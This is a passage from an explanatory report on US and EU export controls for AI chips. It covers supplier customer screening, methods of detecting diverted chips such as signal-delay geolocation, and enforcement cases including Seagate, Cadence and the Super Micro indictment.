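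| A foreign bank handles payments for a Russian arms maker | Can cut off its dollar accounts | Can ban Europeans from dealing with the bank |
| A country keeps re-exporting goods | Can require licences for goods subject to the EAR, including many foreign-made ones | Can ban sales by European companies |

The EU's biggest disadvantage is that its jurisdiction does not follow goods after a lawful sale. If a Malaysian reseller buys European processors and sends them to Russia, the EU can cut off the reseller's future supplies from Europe, but it has no equivalent of the American offence of unlicensed reexport. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could penalise the German company Bosch for supplying foreign-made goods to Huawei.

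The unanimity rule can also slow the EU down. Objections from Austria, Hungary and Slovakia held up the 19th package for weeks, according to Euro2day. A trader that expects to be listed can use such a delay to find another supplier or set up a new company.

The European Union's narrower approach has one advantage for foreign governments. A Turkish reseller can read the re-export clause before signing and refuse the contract, whereas American law may apply to a chip whose origins the reseller cannot trace. But the reseller's choice is limited if all European suppliers must ask for the same promise.

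### AI chips for China

The EU's Russia regulation has no equivalent for AI chips going to China. European exporters have to follow the EU's general regulation on dual-use goods, which requires a licence from national authorities to export listed items. In late 2025 the Commission added some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to the list.

These controls mainly cover goods that leave the EU, such as a server that a distributor ships from Rotterdam to Shanghai. They generally do not apply when a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, and most AI hardware never passes through Europe. The EU also has no counterpart to the American rule on remote access. A Chinese company can rent 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt without an EU licence, although whoever supplies the chips may need an American one.

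The EU could in principle write its own foreign direct product rule, because foundries use ASML's scanners to make all the leading AI chips. Such a rule might require TSMC to get European permission before selling those chips to China. It would contradict the objections European governments have made to American jurisdiction since the pipeline dispute of 1982, and member states would probably find it harder to agree on China than on Russia.

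## How suppliers screen their customers

Many of the American and European rules depend on facts that governments cannot see at the time of a sale, such as who owns the buyer and where it will install the servers. Sellers can find these out more easily, so governments leave most of the checking to them.

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker receives an order from a new company in Osaka for 625 servers with eight H100s each, or 5,000 chips in all. The sale needs no US licence if the buyer is really Japanese and will use the servers itself in Japan. It needs one if the buyer has a Chinese parent, plans to rent most of the chips to Chinese customers or intends to send them to Shenzhen, but the purchase order could look the same in every case.

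### Knowledge and the duty to ask

Some US restrictions apply whatever the seller knows. If the server maker ships an H100 to Shenzhen without a licence, it breaks the rules even if it misread them in good faith. Other restrictions, including the control on remote access, apply only if the seller knows about the forbidden use or user. Under the definition quoted by the law firm MassPoint, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a seller wilfully avoided learning the facts.

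BIS explains how to act on this standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. If nothing about an order looks abnormal, and no specific rule requires a check, the seller can rely on what the customer says. If there is a red flag, or warning sign, the seller can no longer do so. It must ask about the use, the user and the destination, and reconsider everything it knows in light of the answers. If doubts remain, it must drop the sale or give BIS the facts, usually in a licence application, and wait. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it knew.

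A company cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask where the goods are going. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and usually treats it as a reason for a heavier penalty. It can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole company. If a server maker's salesman in Osaka hears that the servers are going to Shenzhen, BIS may treat the company as knowing it too, even if no one told the compliance office.

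For AI chips, BIS has asked for more than this. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out checks that sellers should make on every new customer, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries, even when nothing looks wrong. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* argues that BIS's warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, published the same day as the guidance, in effect passed the agency's own knowledge on to industry.

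### Classifying the product and matching names

The server maker first has to work out which control category its product falls into. It can use the chip designer's classification, do the calculation itself or ask BIS for a formal classification. For an H100 server this is easy because Nvidia publishes the figures. The usual mistakes are to classify the server without considering the chips inside it, or to assume that US law doesn't cover foreign-made products. These mistakes often show up as vague descriptions on the shipping papers, such as "computer parts".

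Suppliers need to take the same care with ordinary products if the buyer is on the Entity List. Bosch supplied Huawei with sensors that BIS says are common in phones and cars. Bosch reported the sales itself, but a Commerce official said it had had "several opportunities to avoid these violations".

Smugglers also misclassify products on purpose. In a case that US prosecutors announced in December 2025, a network allegedly put a made-up brand name on Nvidia chips and declared them as generic computer parts, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

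Next, the seller compares names with the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the main US lists of restricted parties. The seller should check the buyer, the end user, their directors, the freight company and the delivery address. An exact search misses abbreviations, spelling mistakes and different ways of writing a Chinese name in Latin letters, so most screening software scores how similar two names are and raises an alert above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts but increases the risk of missing a listed company.

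Suppose a distributor has 10,000 customers, 5 of whom are on the list it screens against. Its software detects 95% of listed customers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On average, it will find 4.75 listed customers (5 × 0.95) and raise about 200 false alarms (9,995 × 0.02).

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Listed customers detected | 95% | 80% |
| Other customers wrongly flagged | 2% | 0.5% |
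| Average number of listed customers found | 4.75 | 4 |
| False alarms | About 200 | About 50 |
| Alerts reviewed for each real match | About 43 | About 13 |

At half an hour per alert, the low threshold creates about 100 hours of work. Even then, the chance of finding all five listed customers is only 77% (0.95⁵). A reviewer who has dismissed 40 false alarms in a row may also dismiss the real match. One sign of this is a log in which the same person cleared dozens of alerts within a few minutes.

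Better software can reduce false alarms. In 2025 two Federal Reserve researchers, Jeffrey Allen and Max Hatfield, compared large language models with conventional name-matching methods on the kinds of names and addresses that sanctions screening involves. On average, the language models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best conventional method, and their detection rate was 11% higher. A 92% reduction would cut the distributor's false alarms from 200 to 16. But the language models were more than 10,000 times slower, so the researchers suggested using conventional software for easy cases and language models for uncertain ones.

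The study measured only how well software recognises names already on a list. The Osaka company may be an unlisted front, in which case even perfect name matching would miss it.

### Tracing owners and checking the business

The seller therefore has to find out who owns the buyer. For AI chips, this matters even while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, because a company whose ultimate parent is in China needs a licence for the chips wherever it installs them. OFAC's separate 50% rule also still applies. The seller can accept the customer's own statement, look up company registers or pay for a platform that combines public filings from many countries. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a platform with incomplete or old data may miss an owner hidden behind several companies.

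A common mistake is to trace a customer's ownership only as far as the first holding company. A buyer in Osaka might belong to a Singapore company, which in turn belongs to a British Virgin Islands company that does not publish its shareholders. A file that ends with either company does not identify the ultimate parent. BIS considers it a red flag if the seller cannot establish where the parent is headquartered, or if the customer refuses to say.

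The seller should then check that the buyer has a real business at a real address. BIS's warning signs include:

- a home address for an order too large for personal use
- an address that is only a law firm, a virtual office or a shipping company
- an address the same as, or similar to, that of a listed party
- little or no presence online, or suspicious differences between the English and other versions of the company's website.

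A new company may also have replaced one on the Entity List. BIS tells sellers to look for overlap between a customer's managers or senior engineers and those of a listed company, and for orders for a product that the seller designed for a customer that is now listed.

Some warning signs are weak by themselves. BIS advises sellers to check whether the customer was founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began, and considers it a red flag if the customer had never received advanced chips before then. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and many honest AI companies have started since. The Osaka company's founding date is a reason to look at it more closely, but only weak evidence that it is a front.

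Sellers in the United States must also run these checks on American buyers. The network in the December 2025 case used buyers and warehouses inside the country. One of the people prosecutors charged ran an IT company in Virginia, so neither the name nor the address would have looked foreign. Arnold & Porter advises companies to identify the end user of AI chips even in a domestic sale.

### Testing the stated use

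The seller should ask what the chips are for and compare the answer with the customer's line of business. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking company registers, annual reports and financial statements, and give the example of a biology laboratory that uses an unusual amount of computing power. Based on their judgement rather than a test, they rate the method's effectiveness as low because a smuggler can set up or buy a front company in a plausible line of business.

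A data centre's electricity supply is hard to fake. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advises sellers to get a written statement from the data centre that the customer is authorised to operate there and that the site has enough power, cooling and space. It also recommends visiting the site or sending an independent auditor.

**Illustration 2: 5,000 H100s at a 1-megawatt site.** An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 625 servers in the Osaka order would need 6.25 megawatts before cooling. If cooling and other equipment add 30%, the total is about 8.1 megawatts. If the company's data centre has 1 megawatt, it could run only 76 servers, with 608 chips, at 13 kilowatts each including cooling. The company would have nowhere to run the other 549.

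The company may have a good explanation, such as a second site or a plan to install the servers in stages as a new building opens. A promise to find space later should not be enough, so the server maker can check a lease, an electricity contract or a construction schedule, and deliver only what the company can use now.

The test works less well against a careful smuggler, who can name a real data centre with plenty of spare power. The server maker should therefore check with the data centre, using contact details it found independently. A fully equipped 8-megawatt site in Osaka would also be below the 10 megawatts at which BIS recommends additional scrutiny.

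The operator of a site with enough power may also rent the chips to someone in China. In its 2025 guidance, BIS asks cloud providers to confirm that they do not give companies headquartered in China access to such chips to train AI models. The January and November 2026 rules each add checks on remote users.

### Resolving red flags

An order with several warning signs may still be lawful. What matters is whether the seller can confirm the customer's explanation from another source.

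| Red flag | Possible innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A freight company is the final destination | It will store the servers until a building is ready | Confirmation from the data centre that will install them |
| The customer has almost no business history | It is a new subsidiary of an established company | The parent's audited accounts and a call to its head office |
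| The customer declines installation and training | It has its own engineers | A visit to a similar system it already runs |
| The customer offers cash where financing is normal | It has just raised money | Confirmation from its investors or bank |
| A cloud provider will not name its users | It has promised them confidentiality | A review by an independent auditor who can see the names |

The usual mistake is to ask the customer about the problem, file the reply and close the case, so a later investigator will find only documents that came from the customer. Another mistake is to accept each explanation separately. The Osaka company might be new, use a freight company's address and turn down installation, all for good reasons, but a buyer with all three warning signs should have to provide much stronger evidence.

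### Contracts, decisions and records

If the sale still looks lawful, the server maker should get the customer's statements in writing. BIS suggests a signed certification that names the end user, the place of installation and the location of each ultimate parent. The customer should also promise to obey the EAR and to pass the same requirements on to its own buyers. The National Law Review recommends reviewing contracts for statements about ownership, a duty to report a change of control and a right to hold or cancel shipments.

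The right to hold a shipment is especially useful because the seller can use it before losing the goods. Without that right, a seller that becomes suspicious on the day of delivery may have to choose between shipping and breaking its contract. A certification protects the seller less, since a smuggler will sign it. But an honest customer will rarely refuse to sign, so a refusal is grounds for suspicion, and a false certification can help prosecutors later.

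The seller can then ship, refuse, or apply for a licence. BIS wants responsible senior officials at the seller to assess suspicious information. In practice, these officials should not earn commission on the sale, because a sales team may want the order to count towards this quarter's revenue. If the shipping date is earlier than the compliance approval, that is a sign that the sales team did not wait for the approval.

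The EAR generally require companies to keep records for five years. A "no match" printout proves little unless it shows which names and owners the seller checked. The National Law Review advises keeping ownership percentages and the reasons for each decision as well. These records help an honest seller show that it asked sensible questions, even if the customer deceived it.

Screening also has to continue after delivery. BIS may list the Osaka company six months later, so the server maker should recheck its customers' names whenever the lists change. It should also watch for warranty claims from another country or requests for parts that do not fit what the customer bought. If a server it sold in Osaka needs repair in Shenzhen, fixing it could be a separate violation. BIS tells companies not to service or upgrade an item until they have resolved any doubt about whether it had the licence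 it needed.

### What suppliers have disclosed

A supplier can refuse customers that the government has not listed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list about 17 months before BIS listed the company. Legal 500 points out that a customer can lose its supply this way without public notice or a match in a screening search.

A supplier's private ban list, like a public one, can miss a banned company's affiliates. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), the export control expert Chris McGuire asked whether Nvidia's ban on Megaspeed had also covered two related companies, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The government did not answer the question in its statement on the case. If the ban covered only Megaspeed by name, an affiliate could have placed the next order.

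On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls. The committee has three members, will meet at least quarterly, and will hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance. Nvidia's existing compliance and national security teams will report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily business. Their staff will therefore be able to raise concerns with directors, not only with managers who also have to increase sales. But a committee that may meet only four times a year cannot review individual orders, and Nvidia has not said how it will check buyers who go through distributors.

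Server makers depend heavily on resellers' promises. In April 2024 Reuters found from tender documents that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained banned Nvidia chips in servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. Dell and Super Micro said they followed US rules and would act against third parties that did not. Resellers' promises don't help if a server maker's own staff are involved in smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald recount that in 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including one executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China.

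Distributors handle so many products and customers that even a large one can face export restrictions. In October 2025 BIS put Chinese and Hong Kong subsidiaries of Arrow Electronics on the Entity List over American components found in drones used by Iran-backed groups. Less than two weeks later, Arrow said BIS had authorised the subsidiaries to resume business and would remove them from the list.

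TSMC acknowledged in its annual report for 2024 that its position in the supply chain inherently limits what it can know about who uses the finished products. SK Hynix had a similar problem in September 2023, when analysts found its ordinary memory chips in a new Huawei phone, although the company said it had stopped dealing with Huawei after the US restrictions. It opened an investigation and told the US government. High-bandwidth memory is probably easier to track, because few companies can package it and SK Hynix sells it mostly to large chip designers.

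Cloud providers can see more of what happens after the sale, because the customer has to keep logging in. But their customers can also hide behind intermediaries. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese state-linked organisations were using intermediaries to access advanced chips through Amazon's cloud service. Amazon said it complied with US law, which generally allowed such rentals at the time.

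When chipmakers and distributors describe their screening publicly, they mostly make general promises or respond to bad publicity. They rarely say how many customers they refuse or how often they later find that a customer deceived them, so outsiders cannot compare how well they screen.

### Weak incentives down the resale chain

The further a buyer is from the manufacturer, the less reason anyone has to check it carefully. Suppose Nvidia's chips go from a server maker to a distributor, then to a reseller and finally to the Osaka company, by which point Nvidia has already been paid. Avellar and Grunewald explain that neither Nvidia nor the server maker is liable for a later resale unless it had knowledge that the reseller intended to divert the chips. BIS can penalise a company for deliberately avoiding information about diversion, but a manufacturer that sees no red flags does not usually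 have to ask about its customer's customers, and asking would cost money and might turn up a reason to refuse the sale.

Avellar and Grunewald say that exporters' checks are mostly limited to collecting documents and information, citing Grunewald's earlier article *How banned AI chips end up in China*. Exporters typically ask for an address, an incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, all of which a front company can supply. They sometimes compare these with a local business register.

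The reseller knows the most about the final buyer but may have the strongest reason to keep quiet. It also has an innocent reason for secrecy, because a distributor that learns the names of the reseller's customers could sell to them directly.

A reseller that cares only about money may also find diversion worth the risk. Suppose it buys 100 servers for $250,000 each and can sell them to a lawful customer at a 5% profit, or $1.25 million. A buyer who plans to send them to China offers 20% over cost, which would bring a profit of $5 million. The reseller has assets of $1 million and sees a 20% chance of a fine that would take everything it has, including the profit. On average, diversion earns it 0.8 × $5 million − 0.2 × $1 million, or $3.8 million.

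A higher chance of detection or the prospect of prison for its managers would change the reseller's calculation, but a larger fine would not, because the reseller cannot pay more than it has. The calculation is very different for a company like Dell, which has far more to lose than it could gain from one order.

Buyers can also spread their orders across distributors. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), most of the Chinese chip sellers journalists interviewed said they worked with several distributors and used shell companies abroad. An order for 5,000 chips might make a distributor suspicious, but ten orders for 500 chips each from ten companies probably would not. If one distributor refuses, the buyer can try another that doesn't know about the refusal.

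Some researchers want to make checks on intermediaries compulsory. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for stronger, consistently enforced verification requirements for resellers and distributors. Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited auditors confirm that exporters screened any customer who buys more than a set number of chips. BIS would compare the audits with its shipment records to catch exporters that failed to report such customers. No accreditation system exists yet. There would be a conflict of interest if exporters could choose and pay their auditors, though BIS could withdraw accreditation from auditors that were too lenient.

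Nvidia could refuse to supply distributors that will not name the end user, even without a new rule, because distributors need its chips more than it needs any one distributor. The Megaspeed case gives it a reason to do so, since investigators asked for records of indirect sales as well as direct ones. Legal 500 expects suppliers to start asking distributors and resellers for more documents, and to want them faster.

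### When sellers refuse lawful business

Fear of penalties can also make sellers too cautious. In the first illustration, the distributor could refuse every customer its software flagged instead of spending 100 hours on alerts. It would avoid nearly all the listed companies but turn away about 200 customers it could legally sell to. This overcompliance makes sense for the distributor whenever the profit from a sale is less than the cost of checking the customer properly.

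After BIS published its October 2022 controls, ASML told its American employees to stop serving any customers in China while it worked out which factories the rules affected, though the rules covered only some of them. TSMC reportedly halted orders packaged in China even when a BIS-approved packager did the work, according to a CSIS article co-written by a former TSMC lawyer.

Banks have even less information than chip suppliers, because they usually see a payment and an invoice but not the product. BIS (2024) tells banks that a company's presence on one of its lists does not by itself bar them from serving it, but recommends that they "heavily weigh" the listing. A bank that earns little from a listed customer may find it simpler to close the account than to examine every payment, even if the customer mostly buys goods that need no US licence.

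Refusing lawful business can be reasonable. ASML's pause gave it time to read a complicated rule that took effect almost at once, and TSMC had recently discovered that its chips were reaching Huawei. These examples also do not show how often suppliers refuse lawful business. Sellers do not normally have to report the customers they refuse, and a refused customer may never learn why.

Screening probably hurts honest start-ups most, because they look like front companies. Both are often new, with few staff, a small website and no history of buying advanced chips. A large company can answer a seller's questions with audited accounts and a tour of its data centre, but a start-up in Osaka that hasn't signed a lease yet may have little to show. The server maker can easily find another buyer for the same 625 servers.

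## Finding diverted chips and punishing those responsible

Once a server passes the seller's checks and leaves the warehouse, nobody automatically learns where it goes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on detecting diversion through third countries but do not provide a way to do so. Outsiders found some of the best-known cases. TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor and found a chip made by TSMC, and Reuters found banned Nvidia chips listed in Chinese tender documents.

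### How BIS checks buyers abroad

BIS's main tool is the end-use check, in which an American official visits a foreign buyer. The visit may take place before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, describes how a check works. An analyst searches shipping and licence records for risky transactions. An officer works with the American embassy and the host government to arrange a visit, inspects the goods and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer has the item and is using it lawfully, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation. If the officer cannot finish the check, for example because the company has disappeared, the rating is "unverified".

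BIS did 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. These proportions don't apply to trade as a whole, because BIS was looking for risky shipments, though not very systematically. Its analysts searched millions of records by hand and with spreadsheets, and one considered transactions from the past year while another went back five years.

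A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports for a check after delivery, or roughly one in 10,000. Of the 642 checks it had approved over five years, 99 were still open in its computer system, including 23 that officials had never carried out. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors and accepted the audit's recommendations.

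Most AI hardware is even harder for BIS to select for a check. A server shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia, for example, does not appear in the American export records that analysts search. The licence requirement that BIS introduced for Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026 should help, because BIS will learn from applications who is buying.

The agency has grown, but so has its work. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and that its funding roughly doubled. Grunewald's *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (2025) compares the agency's annual budget, then $191 million, to the cost of two fighter jets. The administration's request for 2027 is more than twice that budget. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*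 counts about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all goods worldwide, and one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

### Documents, visits, cameras and returns

Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways to check where chips are. The table gives their effectiveness ratings, which rest on judgement, not tests.

| Method | What it can show | Main costs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
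| Document check | Whether the papers agree about the buyer and the route | Staff time, some of which software could save | Low |
| Site inspection | Whether the chips are in the building that day | Travel, inspectors and the owner's time | High |
| Fixed cameras | Whether the servers stay in place between visits | Secure cameras at every site | Medium |
| Guided video tour | What a visitor would see, through the owner's camera | Staff time at both ends | Medium |
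| Random return request | Whether particular chips are close enough to deliver quickly | Shipping, secure storage and spare chips | High |
| Signal delay | The greatest possible distance between a working chip and a known server | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | High |

For a document check, an auditor picks a sample of chips and compares the licence, invoice and purchase order with the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's records. This can expose a careless diversion, such as when only 60 of 100 shipped servers reached the warehouse. It works best for direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries. After a foreign company resells the chips, BIS may need help from that company's government to see the records, and a determined smuggler can forge them.

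An inspector counts the chips and compares a sample of serial numbers with the records. BIS often lacks good records for this. Export filings list what a company has received over the years, not what it should have now, and the general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory. Labels are also easy to fake. A stronger check is to switch on the chip and verify its identity using the secret key that the manufacturer built into it.

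Even a perfect inspection covers only the sites inspectors know about. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. Inspectors could likewise find every listed chip at a data centre in Johor and miss an unrecorded shipment that its owner sent elsewhere.

A video inspection spares the auditor a trip but is easier to manipulate, especially now that AI can generate convincing live footage. The auditor can make this harder by giving unpredictable instructions, such as asking an employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras can be placed in view of one another, so that if someone covers one lens, another camera records it.

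With random return requests, BIS would name a few chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy or consulate. Suppose the Osaka company from the screening example has sent 500 of its 5,000 H100s to Shenzhen, and BIS asks for 20 chips at random. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the company has diverted only 50, the chance falls to about 18%.

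Returning chips would not be a great burden for owners. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff already replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The government would bear the larger burden, because it would need a register of who owns each chip and embassy staff who can tell a real chip from a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

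### Locating a chip by signal delay

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server at a known location sends a message to a chip and times the reply, the chip cannot be further away than:

**Maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2**

The chip signs its reply with its secret key, so another computer cannot answer for it. Suppose a chip that should be in Johor replies to a server in Singapore after 4 milliseconds. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, the signal can have travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

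If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, so it might be in Shenzhen or still in Johor behind a slow network. A slow reply is therefore only a reason to investigate further, although a fast one can rule out diversion.

The inspecting authority must also decide how slow a reply to accept from honest owners. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, calculate that every extra millisecond of tolerance lets an owner conceal about 100 kilometres of distance. In their simulation of an ordinary 5G mobile network, a limit that accepted 99.9% of honest replies had to be 39 milliseconds above the fastest one. That is enough to conceal roughly 3,900 kilometres, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. A special low-delay network reduced the gap to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. But their design needs a radio inside the chip package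 and a private mobile cell at each data centre, and nobody has built it.

For existing chips, the method needs only new software and a network of timing servers. Even the highest estimate of its annual cost, $12.5 million, is about the price of 500 H100s. Developers have made a basic version work on the H100. The method's main gap is the period before installation, when a chip is not switched on and cannot respond to the servers. If BIS knew when a data centre was due to switch on its chips, though, it could investigate any that did not respond.

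### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which uses data from the servers and communication delays to estimate where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require it for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

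TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect some customers' sites after delivery but has not disclosed any penalty for refusing the software. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as xAI used in a single cluster to train its Grok 3 model. Rajaraman and colleagues object that the owner of the servers installs such software and can remove it. Removing it will attract attention, but Nvidia then has to persuade the owner to allow an inspection.

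The Chip Security Act would require such checks by law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for exported advanced AI chips to detect diversion. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

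The bill is close to passing. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed, agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for decades, and the President has to sign it. The same package includes the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment.

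In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the industry's objection hard to defend.

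The Act might still change little, because the committee's text also lets Commerce choose a weaker mechanism than signal delay, such as "periodic" audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026) objects in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Commerce could solve this problem by making the visits random, which the text permits but does not require.

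### Fines, prison and denial orders

BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the website Live in the Future. The maximum for a $100 million shipment is therefore $200 million. A company can owe a civil penalty even if it did not mean to break the law, though Grunewald reports that BIS is reluctant to impose one without evidence that the company knew.

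To win a criminal conviction, the Justice Department must prove that the defendant broke the rules wilfully. The maximum penalty for each violation is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The fine is small compared with a large chip deal, but prosecutors can also ask the court to confiscate the proceeds. They often add charges such as smuggling or money laundering.

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in any transaction involving items subject to the EAR. Others may not export those items to the denied party or help it obtain them. Unlike an Entity List entry, a denial order can punish an American exporter as well as a foreign buyer. If BIS thinks a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary order without a hearing, for up to 180 days at a time. In settlements, it often suspends a denial order on condition that the company pays the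 settlement and commits no further violations.

### Reaching people and companies abroad

BIS can fine a Malaysian reseller from Washington, but collecting the money is harder because foreign courts generally do not enforce another country's penalties. The reseller will probably pay if it has American assets or wants to keep buying American goods. If it doesn't pay, BIS can put it on the Entity List or issue a denial order. Either measure limits its future business but does not recover what it earned.

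Prosecutors can sometimes reach its money through the correspondent accounts described earlier. If they can trace criminal proceeds to a foreign bank, American law lets them seize an equal sum from that bank's account in New York.

To imprison the reseller's managers, the United States has to arrest them on its own soil or ask another country to hand them over. It has extradition treaties with Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but not with China, Taiwan or the UAE. Most extradition treaties require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in 2018 at the United States' request in a case about business with Iran. The extradition request relied on a bank fraud charge because Canada had no matching sanctions. It is likewise easier to ask a foreign court to extradite someone for lying about who will receive a server than for breaching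 an American licence requirement.

### The main cases

The largest completed cases are against American companies. Seagate agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million over its sales to Huawei of more than 7 million hard disk drives worth about $1.1 billion. BIS claimed jurisdiction over the foreign-made drives because American equipment was used to make them. Seagate said it had believed the sales were lawful. The penalty was about 27% of the value of the sales, although the law allowed up to 200%.

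Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty over transfers to a Chinese military university. The university's supercomputers are thought to support simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence paid $95 million to BIS, according to Fortune (2026), and the total was about $140 million with the criminal fine and forfeiture.

In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for sending $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the highest the law allows. BIS also reached a settlement with the German company Exyte. Mondaq (2026) uses this case to show that transferring even ordinary goods within a foreign country can lead to a penalty if the recipient is on the Entity List.

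Fortune counted nearly $420 million in BIS penalties and forfeitures related to chip technology for China in the year to May 2026. According to Grunewald, the median annual total for all US export cases since 1996 was $13 million. But Applied Materials and Cadence account for more than four-fifths of the roughly $420 million, and neither case involved a reseller of AI chips.

Most prominent cases of alleged AI chip smuggling have not yet led to a conviction. One exception is the case of Hao Global, a Texas company that pleaded guilty along with its owner in October 2025. They were part of the network that allegedly put a made-up brand name on Nvidia chips.

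The biggest pending case is against the three men affiliated with Super Micro, whom US prosecutors charged in March 2026. According to AI CERTs, a training company, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants helped to send about $510 million of them to China in April and May 2025.

According to the indictment, the conspirators filled a warehouse with non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. If this is true, a visitor would have discovered the scheme by switching on a few of the servers. The indictment does not charge Super Micro itself.

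Rajaraman and colleagues describe two other cases, both in California. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with shipping Nvidia chips through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. On 1 October 2026 officers arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business. The indictment alleges more than $300 million of shipments to China by the same route, with false documents about the final user. In both cases, investigators worked out the route from shipping and payment records long after the chips had been shipped.

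Singapore arrested three men in February 2025 and charged them with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about where servers worth $390 million would end up. Singapore can bring such a case without enforcing American export controls, because deceiving a supplier in this way is a crime under its own law.

| Case | Sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Seagate | $300 million penalty | Settled, April 2023 |
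| Cadence | About $140 million in total | Guilty plea and settlement, July 2025 |
| Applied Materials | $252 million penalty | Settled, February 2026 |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Three men in Singapore | $390 million of servers | Charged, February 2025 |
| Three men linked to Super Micro | $2.5 billion of purchases, with $510 million allegedly diverted in weeks | Charged, March 2026 |
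| Earthmade Computer's owner | More than $300 million of servers | Indicted and arrested, October 2026 |

The United States has been much better at fining companies within its reach than at catching foreign resellers and buyers of diverted chips. An American company has records to search and assets to lose, while a reseller in Kuala Lumpur may have neither by the time investigators arrive. The reseller's American partner can still go to prison. CNAS found in 2025 that smuggling to China had rarely led to civil or criminal penalties.

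### When diversion still pays

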